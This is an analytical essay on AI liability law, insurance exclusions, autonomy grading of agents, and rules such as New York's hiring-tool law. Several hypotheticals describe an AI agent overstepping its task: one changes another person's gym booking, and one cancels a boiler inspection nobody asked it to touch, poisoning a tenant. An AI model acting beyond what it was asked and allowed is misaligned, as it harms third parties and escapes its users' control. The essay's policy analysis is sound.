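| EU AI liability directive (withdrawn) | Whoever was at fault | Courts would have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI's output | No, but it excluded AI that only advised a human |

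The core of the autonomy defence is that a system's behaviour was unexpected, and both the AI LEAD Act and the European product directive address this. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would count "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the resulting harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill goes further and would never allow the defence that a model "acted on its own".

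The same case comes out differently under each. Under the AI LEAD Act, Andrew counts as a deployer, which includes people who use AI for personal purposes. He could ask the court to dismiss him if a solvent developer was already in the case and he had not modified or intentionally misused the agent. The booking company would then have to show, among other things, that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as an agent that asks before it changes another person's booking. Its $5,000 loss would qualify because the bill covers financial injury.

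The company could not claim under the European product directive, which compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to their property or private data, not businesses for investigation costs. The directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion might cover OpenClaw, but not a commercial model inside it. The AI LEAD Act's definitions contain no such exclusion, and a volunteer who writes code for an agent that others use could be a "developer".

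The Future of Life Institute's bill covers only general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold protects small firms and universities from lawsuits under it, but it draws the line by size instead of autonomy. A smaller model that removed the same customer would not be covered. Under the bill, deployers can share liability according to their contribution, and contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses are void.

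Congress also has a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That fits the gym case well if "unintended" means that the user didn't intend the action. A developer would then have a reason to show that the user had asked for the harmful act, and Andrew's question about the top of the list would become important evidence.

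The preamble to the withdrawn AI liability directive drew something close to an autonomy line. It excluded cases in which a human assessed the AI's information or advice and then acted on it, because a court could trace the harm to the human's act. A company could therefore have kept a claim outside the directive, and avoided its presumption about causation, by having an employee approve each of the system's recommendations. If that approval was only nominal, the victim would have lost an easier way to prove causation and gained very little protection.

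### Grading agents like cars

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes grading agents on five levels modelled on those used for automated vehicles. The grade would depend on how wide the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. Agents at Levels 1 and 2 do narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user would carry most of the liability. A Level 5 agent plans and acts with minimal intervention, and more of the liability would fall on developers.

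Interface is less definite about the middle levels. Its summary starts to move responsibility towards developers at Level 3, but its main text treats users as "in charge" of agents up to Level 3 and moves responsibility away from them at Level 4. An insurer or a court would need to know at which level the shift begins.

The proposal's best argument is that if Level 5 agents carried a higher standard of care, developers might prefer to build Level 3 or 4 agents that ask before they spend money. Without different standards, Interface argues, developers would have little reason to give users real control. The same step up in liability could lead a carmaker to keep its product below the line, but with agents it might improve safety, because an agent can wait for an answer in a way that a car approaching a stationary van cannot.

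Interface acknowledges that nobody authorises agents before people use them, whereas the British government will authorise self-driving cars, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure an agent's autonomy. It also acknowledges that a user who knows Level 5 shields him from liability may deploy a powerful agent carelessly, so it wants both sides to keep some responsibility. The British analogy is looser than the brief implies, because Britain's test has no levels.

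### Who sets the grade

A carmaker largely determines the human's role through the car's design, but control over an agent is more divided. The developer decides which actions trigger an approval prompt, what the prompt says, and whether users can switch prompts off. A company that deploys the agent decides which accounts and tools it can reach. The user may click "always allow" on the first day. The same agent could be at Level 2 in one office and Level 5 in another, or switch between them within an afternoon.

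Each party can therefore influence the grade and then point to the others' choices. If Andrew had switched off the prompts, the developer would say that he had made the agent autonomous. Andrew would reply that the developer had offered the switch and that the agent was useless with the prompts on. A grade based only on how autonomous the agent was at the time would help Andrew, even though he had raised it. It would be fairer to ask who chose the setting and whether that person understood what it allowed.

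Approval prompts lower an agent's grade of autonomy only if people use them to review what the agent is about to do. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure does not show that they approved without reading, since most requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic's earlier *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also reported that confining the agent to a restricted area of the computer cut prompts by 84% in internal use.

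Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code, a coding agent, approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Instead of approving each step, they seem to watch for trouble, which may be a sensible way to supervise. Many of these users are programmers who can read a command, and somebody using an agent to book a gym class would be less able to judge a technical request.

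People stop reading approval requests because reading them takes time and rarely catches anything harmful. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who takes 10 seconds to read each request spends about 33 minutes a day to catch one harmful request every five days. If she approves requests without reading them, she is still recorded as having approved everything, but she supervises the agent in name only.

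Lee and colleagues list approval gates and logs among the evidence that can help a defendant show that it supervised a system reasonably. The advice is sound, but a defendant can benefit from having a gate even if the gate doesn't work. A log can also help the other side, for example by showing that an employee approved 400 actions in an hour. ASD recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks and having people review and approve what they do. Booking a gym class would have seemed low-risk, and people are probably least careful about approvals when little seems to be at stake.

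Terms of service can change who pays without changing how the agent works. Morrissey, Mellifont and Maxwell, of the Australian law firm Wotton Kearney, write that vendors' standard terms often try to place the risk of AI errors on the end user. PYMNTS reports that lawyers advise agent developers to define in their terms what authority the user delegates, and to obtain clear consent to support a defence against claims of unauthorised access. Andrew's consent could not authorise entry to the gym's system, and the terms would not bind the booking company, but they could decide whether Andrew or the developer ultimately pays the $5,000.

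The AI LEAD Act would make terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by an AI product. An approval prompt is harder to invalidate because it records a user's choice and does not expressly limit anyone's liability. If disclaimers became unenforceable, developers would have more reason to rely on prompts. A claimant could still argue that the prompt was part of a defective design by showing that a clearer warning, or a block on changing other people's bookings, was a reasonable alternative.

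## Autonomy as defined in insurance policies

If a court orders a firm to pay a victim $1 million, but the firm has only $200,000 and no insurance for the claim, the victim will collect at most $200,000. The wording of the firm's liability policy can therefore matter more to the victim than the statute that made the firm liable.

A policy's insuring clause lists the kinds of harm the insurer will pay for, such as bodily injury. Definitions settle what the words in that clause mean, and exclusions remove some of that harm from cover. American courts generally expect the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, and they read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour.

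Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered many losses involving it by default. Lyons, a writer on insurance coverage, calls this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The law firm Ropes & Gray notes, however, that a mistake like the one Air Canada's chatbot made is not a cyber incident, and that whether any other policy covers it will often depend on wording written before the technology existed. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to check whether an AI-generated error counts as a "professional service" and whether AI output can be an "instruction" under a policy against crime. Both questions are about whether a machine can do something the drafters expected a person to do.

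### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Most American general liability insurers build their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third exclusion applies to injury and damage from a firm's products and finished work.

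All three exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. Verisk told The Insurer that its customers saw unique risks in generative AI, while other AI had been in use for decades (Gale, *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, 2025).

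Insurers also worry that one error can lead to many claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, which could lead to thousands of identical claims. The concern is reasonable, but ISO's wording may not cover this example, because a system that only sorts good parts from bad does not obviously create content.

W. R. Berkley, a US commercial insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Berkley's definition of AI closely follows one that the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, agreed on for use in legislation. The definition includes machine-based systems that infer from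 their input how to generate output, and Gale observes that even a statistical model might qualify.

Other definitions are less careful. Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative AI as the content an AI tool produces, rather than the tool itself.

US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers filed, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). A filing allows an insurer to use a form but does not show how many policies contain it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

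### Two poisoned tenants

Suppose an employee of a firm that manages rented flats asks a chatbot whether a boiler with a certain fault code can safely run until Monday. The chatbot wrongly answers yes, the employee leaves the boiler on, and a tenant suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. At another firm, an AI agent that manages the repairs calendar cancels a boiler inspection to resolve a scheduling clash nobody asked it to fix, and a tenant there is poisoned too.

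The table applies three exclusions to both claims, as if each were part of the firm's general liability policy. The last comes from *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026), which describes it as wording that some insurers already use.

| Exclusion | Employee relies on a chatbot | Agent acts unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Harm "arising out of" generative AI (ISO) | Probably no cover, though the firm can argue that the employee's decision caused the harm | Probably no cover if the agent runs on a language model; cover is more likely if it is an ordinary scheduling program |
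| Any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI (Berkley) | No cover | No cover, and a simple statistical model may be enough |
| Claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI "by the insured" | No cover | Open to dispute, because nobody at the firm told the agent to cancel anything |

The ISO and Berkley exclusions depend on the technology involved, not on how autonomously it acted. A firm can lose its cover whether an employee made the final decision or an AI agent acted alone. Adding a human supervisor may prevent the harm, but it does little to bring the claim back within the policy. The exclusions therefore give firms no reason to appoint a nominal supervisor and don't reward them for appointing a good one.

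The third exclusion comes closer to drawing a line at autonomy, and it reverses the usual incentive. The firm would argue that the agent acted on its own, so the firm was not "using" it. The insurer would reply that deploying an agent is using it, which seems the more natural reading. California's ban on the autonomy defence protects the injured tenant and has no obvious bearing on the firm's dispute with its insurer.

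### Policies that cover AI errors

Some insurers now sell the cover that others are removing. Armilla, a Toronto firm whose policies are underwritten at Lloyd's of London, covers mistakes by AI agents, including wrong decisions and "failures to escalate" a decision to a person. Its limits are up to $25 million in total and $5 million per model. According to Armilla's 2026 announcement, its cover for model errors applies to other people's financial losses from hallucination, inaccuracy, drift (a gradual loss of accuracy) or "measurable underperformance".

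The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI agents, which Fortune (2025) describes as systems that make decisions and act "without constant human oversight". The newsletter Why You Should Join says a developer must pass an audit against AIUC's own standard before it can be insured. AIUC renews the certificate each year, repeats the technical tests at least quarterly, and bases the price of coverage on the audit.

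Under Munich Re's aiSure, by contrast, the seller of an AI system guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. If the seller guarantees that a boiler chatbot is right 97% of the time, the chatbot could make 30 mistakes in 1,000 answers and still meet the guarantee, even if one of them poisoned a tenant. A guarantee of average performance therefore protects a buyer if the system performs worse than promised, but not if a system that performs as promised makes a harmful mistake. Armilla's wording lists inaccuracies separately from underperformance, so it should be more useful in that case.

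HSB, part of Munich Re, sells small businesses insurance that it presents as filling the gap left by ISO's exclusions. According to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, it covers claims for injury, damage or advertising harm "arising from the business' AI usage". The claims of both poisoned tenants seem to fit that description.

These descriptions mention human oversight mainly as something that can fail. If an agent cancels the inspection when it should have asked a person first, that is close to what Armilla means by a failure to escalate. Insurers say less in public about whether a firm must have people approve certain actions to stay covered. Any such conditions would be in the contracts, which insurers generally do not publish.

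Cover for AI claims can also be much smaller than a policy's overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a cyber programme with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim because of a sublimit.

### Do insurers define AI broadly only when they exclude it?

An insurer would save money by defining AI broadly in its exclusions and narrowly in its cover. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a rough test of this in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, which compares 55 AI threats, such as hallucination and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions.

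| Product or exclusion | Effect | Threats it addresses, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's agent liability cover | Covers | 44 |
| AI endorsement from Coalition, a cyber insurer | Covers | 41 |
| Armilla's liability cover | Covers | 30 |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Covers | 12 |
| Berkley's exclusion for directors' and professional policies | Excludes | 39 |
| ISO's generative AI exclusions | Excludes | 3 |

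The policy wording does not support the hypothesis. Berkley's exclusion is broad and aiSure's cover is narrow, as the hypothesis predicts, but AIUC's cover is the broadest of all and ISO's exclusions apply only to generative AI. HSB's cover for "AI usage" is meant to fill the gap left by the ISO exclusions, but it is wider than those exclusions. Embroker, which insures technology companies, covers both services delivered through AI and products with AI built in.

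The test's method favours this result. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, but counted ISO's exclusions only where the wording clearly applied. They expect ISO's forms to reach further in practice, and the insurers' contracts to cover fewer threats than their marketing names. A comparison of full contracts could therefore still support the hypothesis.

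Insurers who cover AI limit what they might pay through caps, audits and lists of named errors, so they don't need a narrow definition of AI. An exclusion has no such limit, so a firm with a $2 million AI claim can lose cover for the full amount.

### What American motor insurers asked for

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) represents more than 1,400 US insurers. In 2019 its members wrote 46% of the country's motor insurance and 29% of its business insurance. While British insurers argued over which cars counted as automated, NAMIC focused on cars in which the human and the system share control.

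Karol (2019), in *Responsibility Assessment Standards for Conditional Automation/Dual Control Vehicles*, proposed a series of questions for sorting crashes into "driver responsible" and "vehicle responsible". They include:

- whether the system was engaged
- whether the car required or notified the occupant to take control
- whether the occupant knew the system's limits
- whether it was reasonable for the occupant to take control
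- whether what the occupant did, or should have done, contributed to the crash

The question about reasonableness would help the woman whose car gave her control one second before it hit the broken-down van. But under a note to the question about limits, the test is whether the occupant was informed of the limits and agreed to them. A maker could meet that test with a screen that drivers accept without reading, much like an approval prompt for an AI agent.

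Karol, NAMIC's general counsel for federal matters, wanted carmakers to voluntarily publish what each model could and could not do. He argued that this would let them explain their vehicles without fitting them into "a rigid regulatory category". He also pointed out that better disclosure could help protect carmakers from liability when drivers misuse their products.

The *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (NAMIC), made to a House of Representatives subcommittee in February 2020, called for government standards to supplement carmakers' self-certification, with third parties validating the design and testing. NAMIC saw many downsides in requiring approval before sale. It also wanted Congress to address insurers' access to crash and incident data, which they would use for underwriting and pricing.

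NAMIC held that automated driving does not fundamentally change the legal theories of liability for crashes, and it did not ask Congress to move liability to manufacturers. The data it wanted would have helped its members set prices and decide who was responsible, and could also have improved safety. To support its safety case, NAMIC cited insurers' record, including their campaign for seat belts and air bags when carmakers were reluctant to provide them.

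A move from motor cover to product liability cover would reduce its members' main business. In the sensor example earlier, drivers and their insurers pay $270 per car per year below the autonomy line and nothing above it. Moving a million cars above the line would therefore remove $270 million a year in motor claims, along with the premiums that pay for them. Some of that money might return as product liability premiums, but it would come from a few large carmakers instead of a million drivers, and carmakers can bear much of the risk themselves.

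Insurers' risk would also change, because a software fault could affect every car of one model, whereas a million drivers will not all make the same mistake on the same day. Insurers' experience in pricing drivers by age and record would also be less useful. A diagram in Karol's paper marks a car with no occupant control as the only stage at which "driver" insurance is unnecessary, so cars with shared control, the subject of his paper, would still need it. NAMIC's members therefore have an interest in how such cars are classified, but the papers do not show that this interest determined their proposals.

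### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers have a reason to prevent the accidents they pay for. They can inspect systems, charge less for safer ones, or refuse to insure the least safe. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, predicts that AI liability insurers will act as private regulators that audit systems and refuse to cover unsafe designs, much as some cyber insurers already require particular security controls.

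*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when such regulation reduces harm. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, but the paper gives considerable weight to evidence against the idea. The main problem is moral hazard, meaning a firm has less reason to be careful once somebody else pays for its accidents.

In a hypothetical example, a firm with $1 million in assets runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. A safeguard costing $30,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $50,000 of expected harm each year.

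| The firm's position | What the firm saves by adding the safeguard |
|---|---|
| No insurance, or an exclusion applies | $5,000 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer never checks for the safeguard | $0 |
| Full insurance, and the premium reflects the safeguard | $50,000 |

The uninsured firm saves only $5,000 because it can lose no more than its $1 million. Only an insurer that checks gives the firm a reason to spend the $30,000. An insurer that doesn't check is slightly worse than no insurance.

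The firm also has to buy the policy. It probably would not do so voluntarily, because it would pay at least $50,000 in premiums to avoid an expected loss of $10,000 or less. Someone else, such as a legislature or a customer, has to insist. AIUC relies partly on customers, since a business may want to see the developer's certificate before it buys an AI agent.

Trout finds less room for insurance to help where a product harms its own buyers, because sellers already risk losing customers. Insurance should help most with catastrophic harm to outsiders, but policies typically exclude such harm. Trout therefore proposes that the law require major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. The law would also forbid them from insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

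Critics cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Box-ticking is an obvious risk with human supervision too. If an insurer offers a discount for having a human approve an agent's actions, a firm can earn it by naming someone who barely reviews them. The insurer could ask for the approval log, judge whether that person had time to review anything, and price the policy accordingly.

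Insurers also need a record of losses to price cover well, and AI insurers have hardly begun to build one. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched their 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public incidents are a poor measure of what insurers pay, since a firm whose model slowly becomes less accurate has little reason to announce it. Still, the mismatch suggests that insurers have not yet based their cover on what goes wrong most often.

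Exclusions slow that learning. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that an insurer that excludes AI has left the market and gathers no claims data from which it could learn how to return.

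## Whether liability moves the line, and what that does to safety

The evidence from roads, clinics, AI agents and insurance supports some of the four premises much better than others.

A system's legal category affects who pays, but often less than the statutes suggest. If its customer drove carelessly, a British motor insurer compensates a pedestrian whether or not the car is classed as autonomous. Tesla faces a $243 million judgment over a car classed as driver assistance. Berkley's AI exclusion removes a firm's cover even if an employee made the final decision. Where the category has such a small or uncertain effect on liability, liability alone gives nobody a strong reason to move the line.

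The parties can clearly influence the category. Carmakers in California choose their own rating, and software companies, insurers and trade associations have all sent regulators the wording they want. It is less clear that they push for the category under which they would pay less. British insurers did in the dispute over lane keeping, but carmakers in the same dispute asked for the higher category, even though insurers would then have had more payments to try to recover from them.

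The premise about safety is the hardest to test because testing it requires knowing how safe a system is without supervision. Regulators often lack that information, in some cases because of the autonomy line.

### Other reasons for a line to fall where it does

Five other explanations compete with liability. Each predicts something that liability does not.

| Explanation | Its distinctive prediction | A case that fits |
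|---|---|---|
| Engineering limits | A maker gives a system the same rating everywhere, whoever pays, and raises the rating once the system makes fewer errors | Mercedes limited Drive Pilot to slow traffic, daylight and certain freeways |
| Views about safety | People with nothing to pay take the same side, and a party keeps its position when somebody else becomes liable | British road safety groups shared the insurers' doubts about lane keeping |
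| Compliance cost | Parties fight over lines that trigger only permits, audits or reports, and lose interest when those duties become lighter | Tesla opposed quarterly reports that would not have changed who pays for a crash |
| Marketing | Firms use words that suggest autonomy even though a claimant could quote them in court | Tesla called a service with a driver "Robotaxi" |
| Drafting convenience | Drafters copy an existing definition, and its odd results help and hurt every side | A Nevada statute borrowed SAE's levels, and Berkley's exclusion follows the OECD's definition of AI |

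More than one explanation can be true of the same decision, such as Mercedes's choice to leave Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class.

A change in who pays, with nothing else changing, would help to tell the explanations apart. The 2025 jury verdict against Tesla came fairly close to this. It raised the cost a carmaker should expect from driver assistance, and so reduced the extra liability it would take on by crossing the line. If fear of liability was the main thing holding carmakers back, more of them should have become willing to cross. Since then, General Motors has announced an "eyes-off" system for 2028, but Mercedes has moved the other way and Ford has given a later date than it first planned. This is evidence against liability as the main cause, but it is weak because product plans take years to change and a court could still reduce or erase the award.

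### New York's hiring law

The best-measured case of possible avoidance comes from hiring software, where crossing the line brings a regulatory duty rather than liability.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Other laws prohibit discrimination whether or not the employer uses such a tool, so this line determines who has to measure bias but not who is liable for it.

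The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and had to write rules for it. Its first draft, on which it took comments until October 2022, said that software substantially assists a decision only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies solely on the software's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to "overrule or modify" conclusions from other factors, including human decisions

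This definition is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "substantially assist". CDT (2022), a civil rights group that works on technology, objected that the law might cover a tool with 15% of the weight in a hiring decision but not one with 40%. An employer that gives a software score 40%, an interview 40% and references 20% owes no audit, because the score does not outweigh the interview. If another employer gives a score 15% and spreads the remaining 85% evenly over ten other criteria, the score has the most weight and the law applies. CDT also pointed out that an employer could weight several tools equally, and the law would then cover none of them.

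Industry groups asked DCWP to narrow the draft further. BSA, which represents business software companies including Workday, IBM and Microsoft, wanted the words "or modify" deleted. It argued in its *Comments on … Proposed Rules Implementing Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022) that the law sets "a relatively high threshold", which a tool that merely contributes to a decision does not meet. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) wanted to remove the whole condition about overruling people, or at least "or modify", and to exempt software that searches résumés for qualifications. It argued that most employers use the software as one factor among many, that hiring managers decide how much to rely on it, and that broad rules would create uncertainty when some businesses receive more applications than they can review.

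DCWP deleted "or modify" from its revised draft and kept the rest of the condition. BSA welcomed the change in its *Comments on … Revised Proposed Rules Implementing Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023). The New York Civil Liberties Union (2023) told the department that the revised draft still did not fix the problems the group had identified. The rule adopted in April 2023 kept the narrow definition, according to the law firm Proskauer, although it widened the range of statistical techniques that count.

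So industry got a small part of what it asked for. The larger narrowing, from "substantially assist" to the test based on weights, was already in DCWP's first draft, so the comments on that draft cannot explain it. DCWP may have wanted a test that employers could apply without guessing what "substantially" means. The groups that asked for further cuts represented companies that sell the tools and companies that use them, and both would avoid the cost of audits. In their comments, they cited clarity and workload and did not mention lawsuits by rejected applicants.

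### What the missing audits show

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The study does not conclude from these figures that employers are evading the law en masse. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email, decided not to publish its audit, or concluded that its tool falls outside the definition. The students may also have missed the page, and the researchers found two more audits after writing to employers. An outside observer cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers call the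 situation "null compliance" because they could count the employers that complied but had no way to count those that broke the law.

Some employers had an innocent reason. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools altogether. One firm told the Cornell researchers that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

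Other evidence suggests that firms were avoiding the law. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The published results were also suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told the researchers in separate interviews that many tools on the market score below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

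Liability may influence whether employers publish their audits. New York does not forbid an employer to use a tool with a ratio of 0.7, but the employer has to publish the number, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it in a discrimination claim. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for hiding an audit at $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. A lawyer might therefore advise an employer that withholding the audit is the smaller financial risk. The study found a pattern consistent with such advice, but no direct evidence that lawyers gave it.

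In a later, broader count, Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 audit reports published up to early November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The count confirms that publication is rare, but it doesn't show how many of the other 98% were required to do an audit.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period under review (Hoodline (2026)), perhaps partly because complaints went astray. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, and that one caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies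 and found very little wrong, whereas the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations.

Those 32 companies had all published an audit, so they had already accepted that the law applied to them. The Comptroller's finding is good evidence that some posted audits are poor, but weak evidence about employers that decided the law did not apply to them. To find other companies that the law might cover, the Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which DCWP did not routinely do. DCWP replied that it saw no sign of widespread non-compliance. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding possible violations that nobody had complained about.

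DCWP may now investigate more closely, since it has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. If DCWP asked a random sample of employers how they weight their software's scores and checked the answers against their hiring records, it would learn more about avoidance than all the website searches so far have shown.

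### SCHUFA: a line that a court moved back

European data protection law has a similar test. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can stay outside that wording by having a person make the final decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. After a lender refused a loan to someone known in the case as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. If that was right, SCHUFA had made no automated decision and had no duty to explain one.

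The EU Court of Justice rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm TLT, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a score was poor. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank, which had to explain its decision, would not know how the score worked.

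Under the judgment, the law's reach depends on how much the person making the final decision relies on the software. Having a bank employee sign every refusal that the score suggests no longer keeps the score outside the law. But the court did not say what share of refusals amounts to drawing strongly on a score, and it sent the case back to Germany to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring (Michalsons). The result also depended on the German court's description of how clients use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A credit agency whose clients refuse somewhat fewer people with poor scores could argue that the description does not fit it.

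### Colorado's change of wording

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered a system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision about a person, such as an employment decision. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that covers software that "materially influences" such a decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people (ZwillGen). The replacement will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

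Lawyers disagree about whether this moved the line up or down. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin says the threshold may be lower, since a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. ZwillGen and the law-firm privacy blog Byte Back (2026) call the new scope narrower. Both readings are reasonable, because a score with a small weight now meets the test's size requirement, but the software is not covered if its score made no difference to the result.

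The change is poor evidence for the liability explanation. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) considers the change a likely response to federal pressure, because a presidential order of December 2025 criticised the Colorado law by name and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The new statute also replaces many of the old duties with lighter ones, mostly about transparency, so companies have less to gain by staying outside it, whatever the wording of the test.

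Two imaginary employers show how much the choice of test matters. At one, a recruiter officially gives a software score and her own reading of the résumé equal weight, but she rejects nearly everyone with a low score. At the other, the score counts for 15% of the decision, more than any other factor, but seldom changes who gets the job.

| | New York City's rule | The SCHUFA reasoning, if courts apply it to hiring | Colorado's new test |
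|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on paper, but the recruiter nearly always follows a low score | Outside, if DCWP accepts the weights on paper | Inside | Inside |
| Largest weight, but the score seldom changes the result | Inside | Probably outside | Depends on whether it affected the outcome |

The New York rule comes out worst because it leaves applicants assessed by the more influential tool without an audit. An employer can also avoid the rule by lowering a weight from 51% to 50%, which would hardly change whom it hires. The rule's advantage is that an employer can apply it before using the software, whereas a test based on real influence needs records of what people did with the scores.

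### Uncounted incidents and untested systems

When a system is in the wrong category, the people it affects can lose protection in several ways. The simplest is that nobody counts what goes wrong. American carmakers do not have to report a Level 2 crash that only damages property, and Tesla's supervised ride service in California does not have to log its stoppages as Waymo does. A regulator comparing the two categories will then see more trouble in the one with better records. In New York, nobody even knows how many employers use hiring software that the law should cover, so researchers cannot tell whether bias in these tools is rising or falling.

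A duty to test may also not apply. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers can lease the same model from the same vendor, yet an applicant to both may have the protection of an audit at only one, though any bias in the model is the same at both. Similarly, a maker that rates its car at Level 2 never has to apply to California's DMV, and a software company that meets the criteria for exempt decision support submits nothing to FDA.

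The problems in New York's published audits suggest that testing duties achieve less than they seem to if nobody checks the tests. Moving a system into the stricter category there would do little for safety until DCWP reviewed the audits properly.

### What people can and cannot supervise

A line that relies on human supervision can also give people a task they cannot do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this effectively, without testing the assumption, and create a false sense of security. He also argues that the policies let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause.

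In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable driving system on a test track for about half an hour. The system then failed to avoid an obstacle in the lane. Although the drivers knew the system's limits and were looking at the obstacle, 21 (28%) hit it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but they seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A camera pointed at the driver's face would not detect that expectation.

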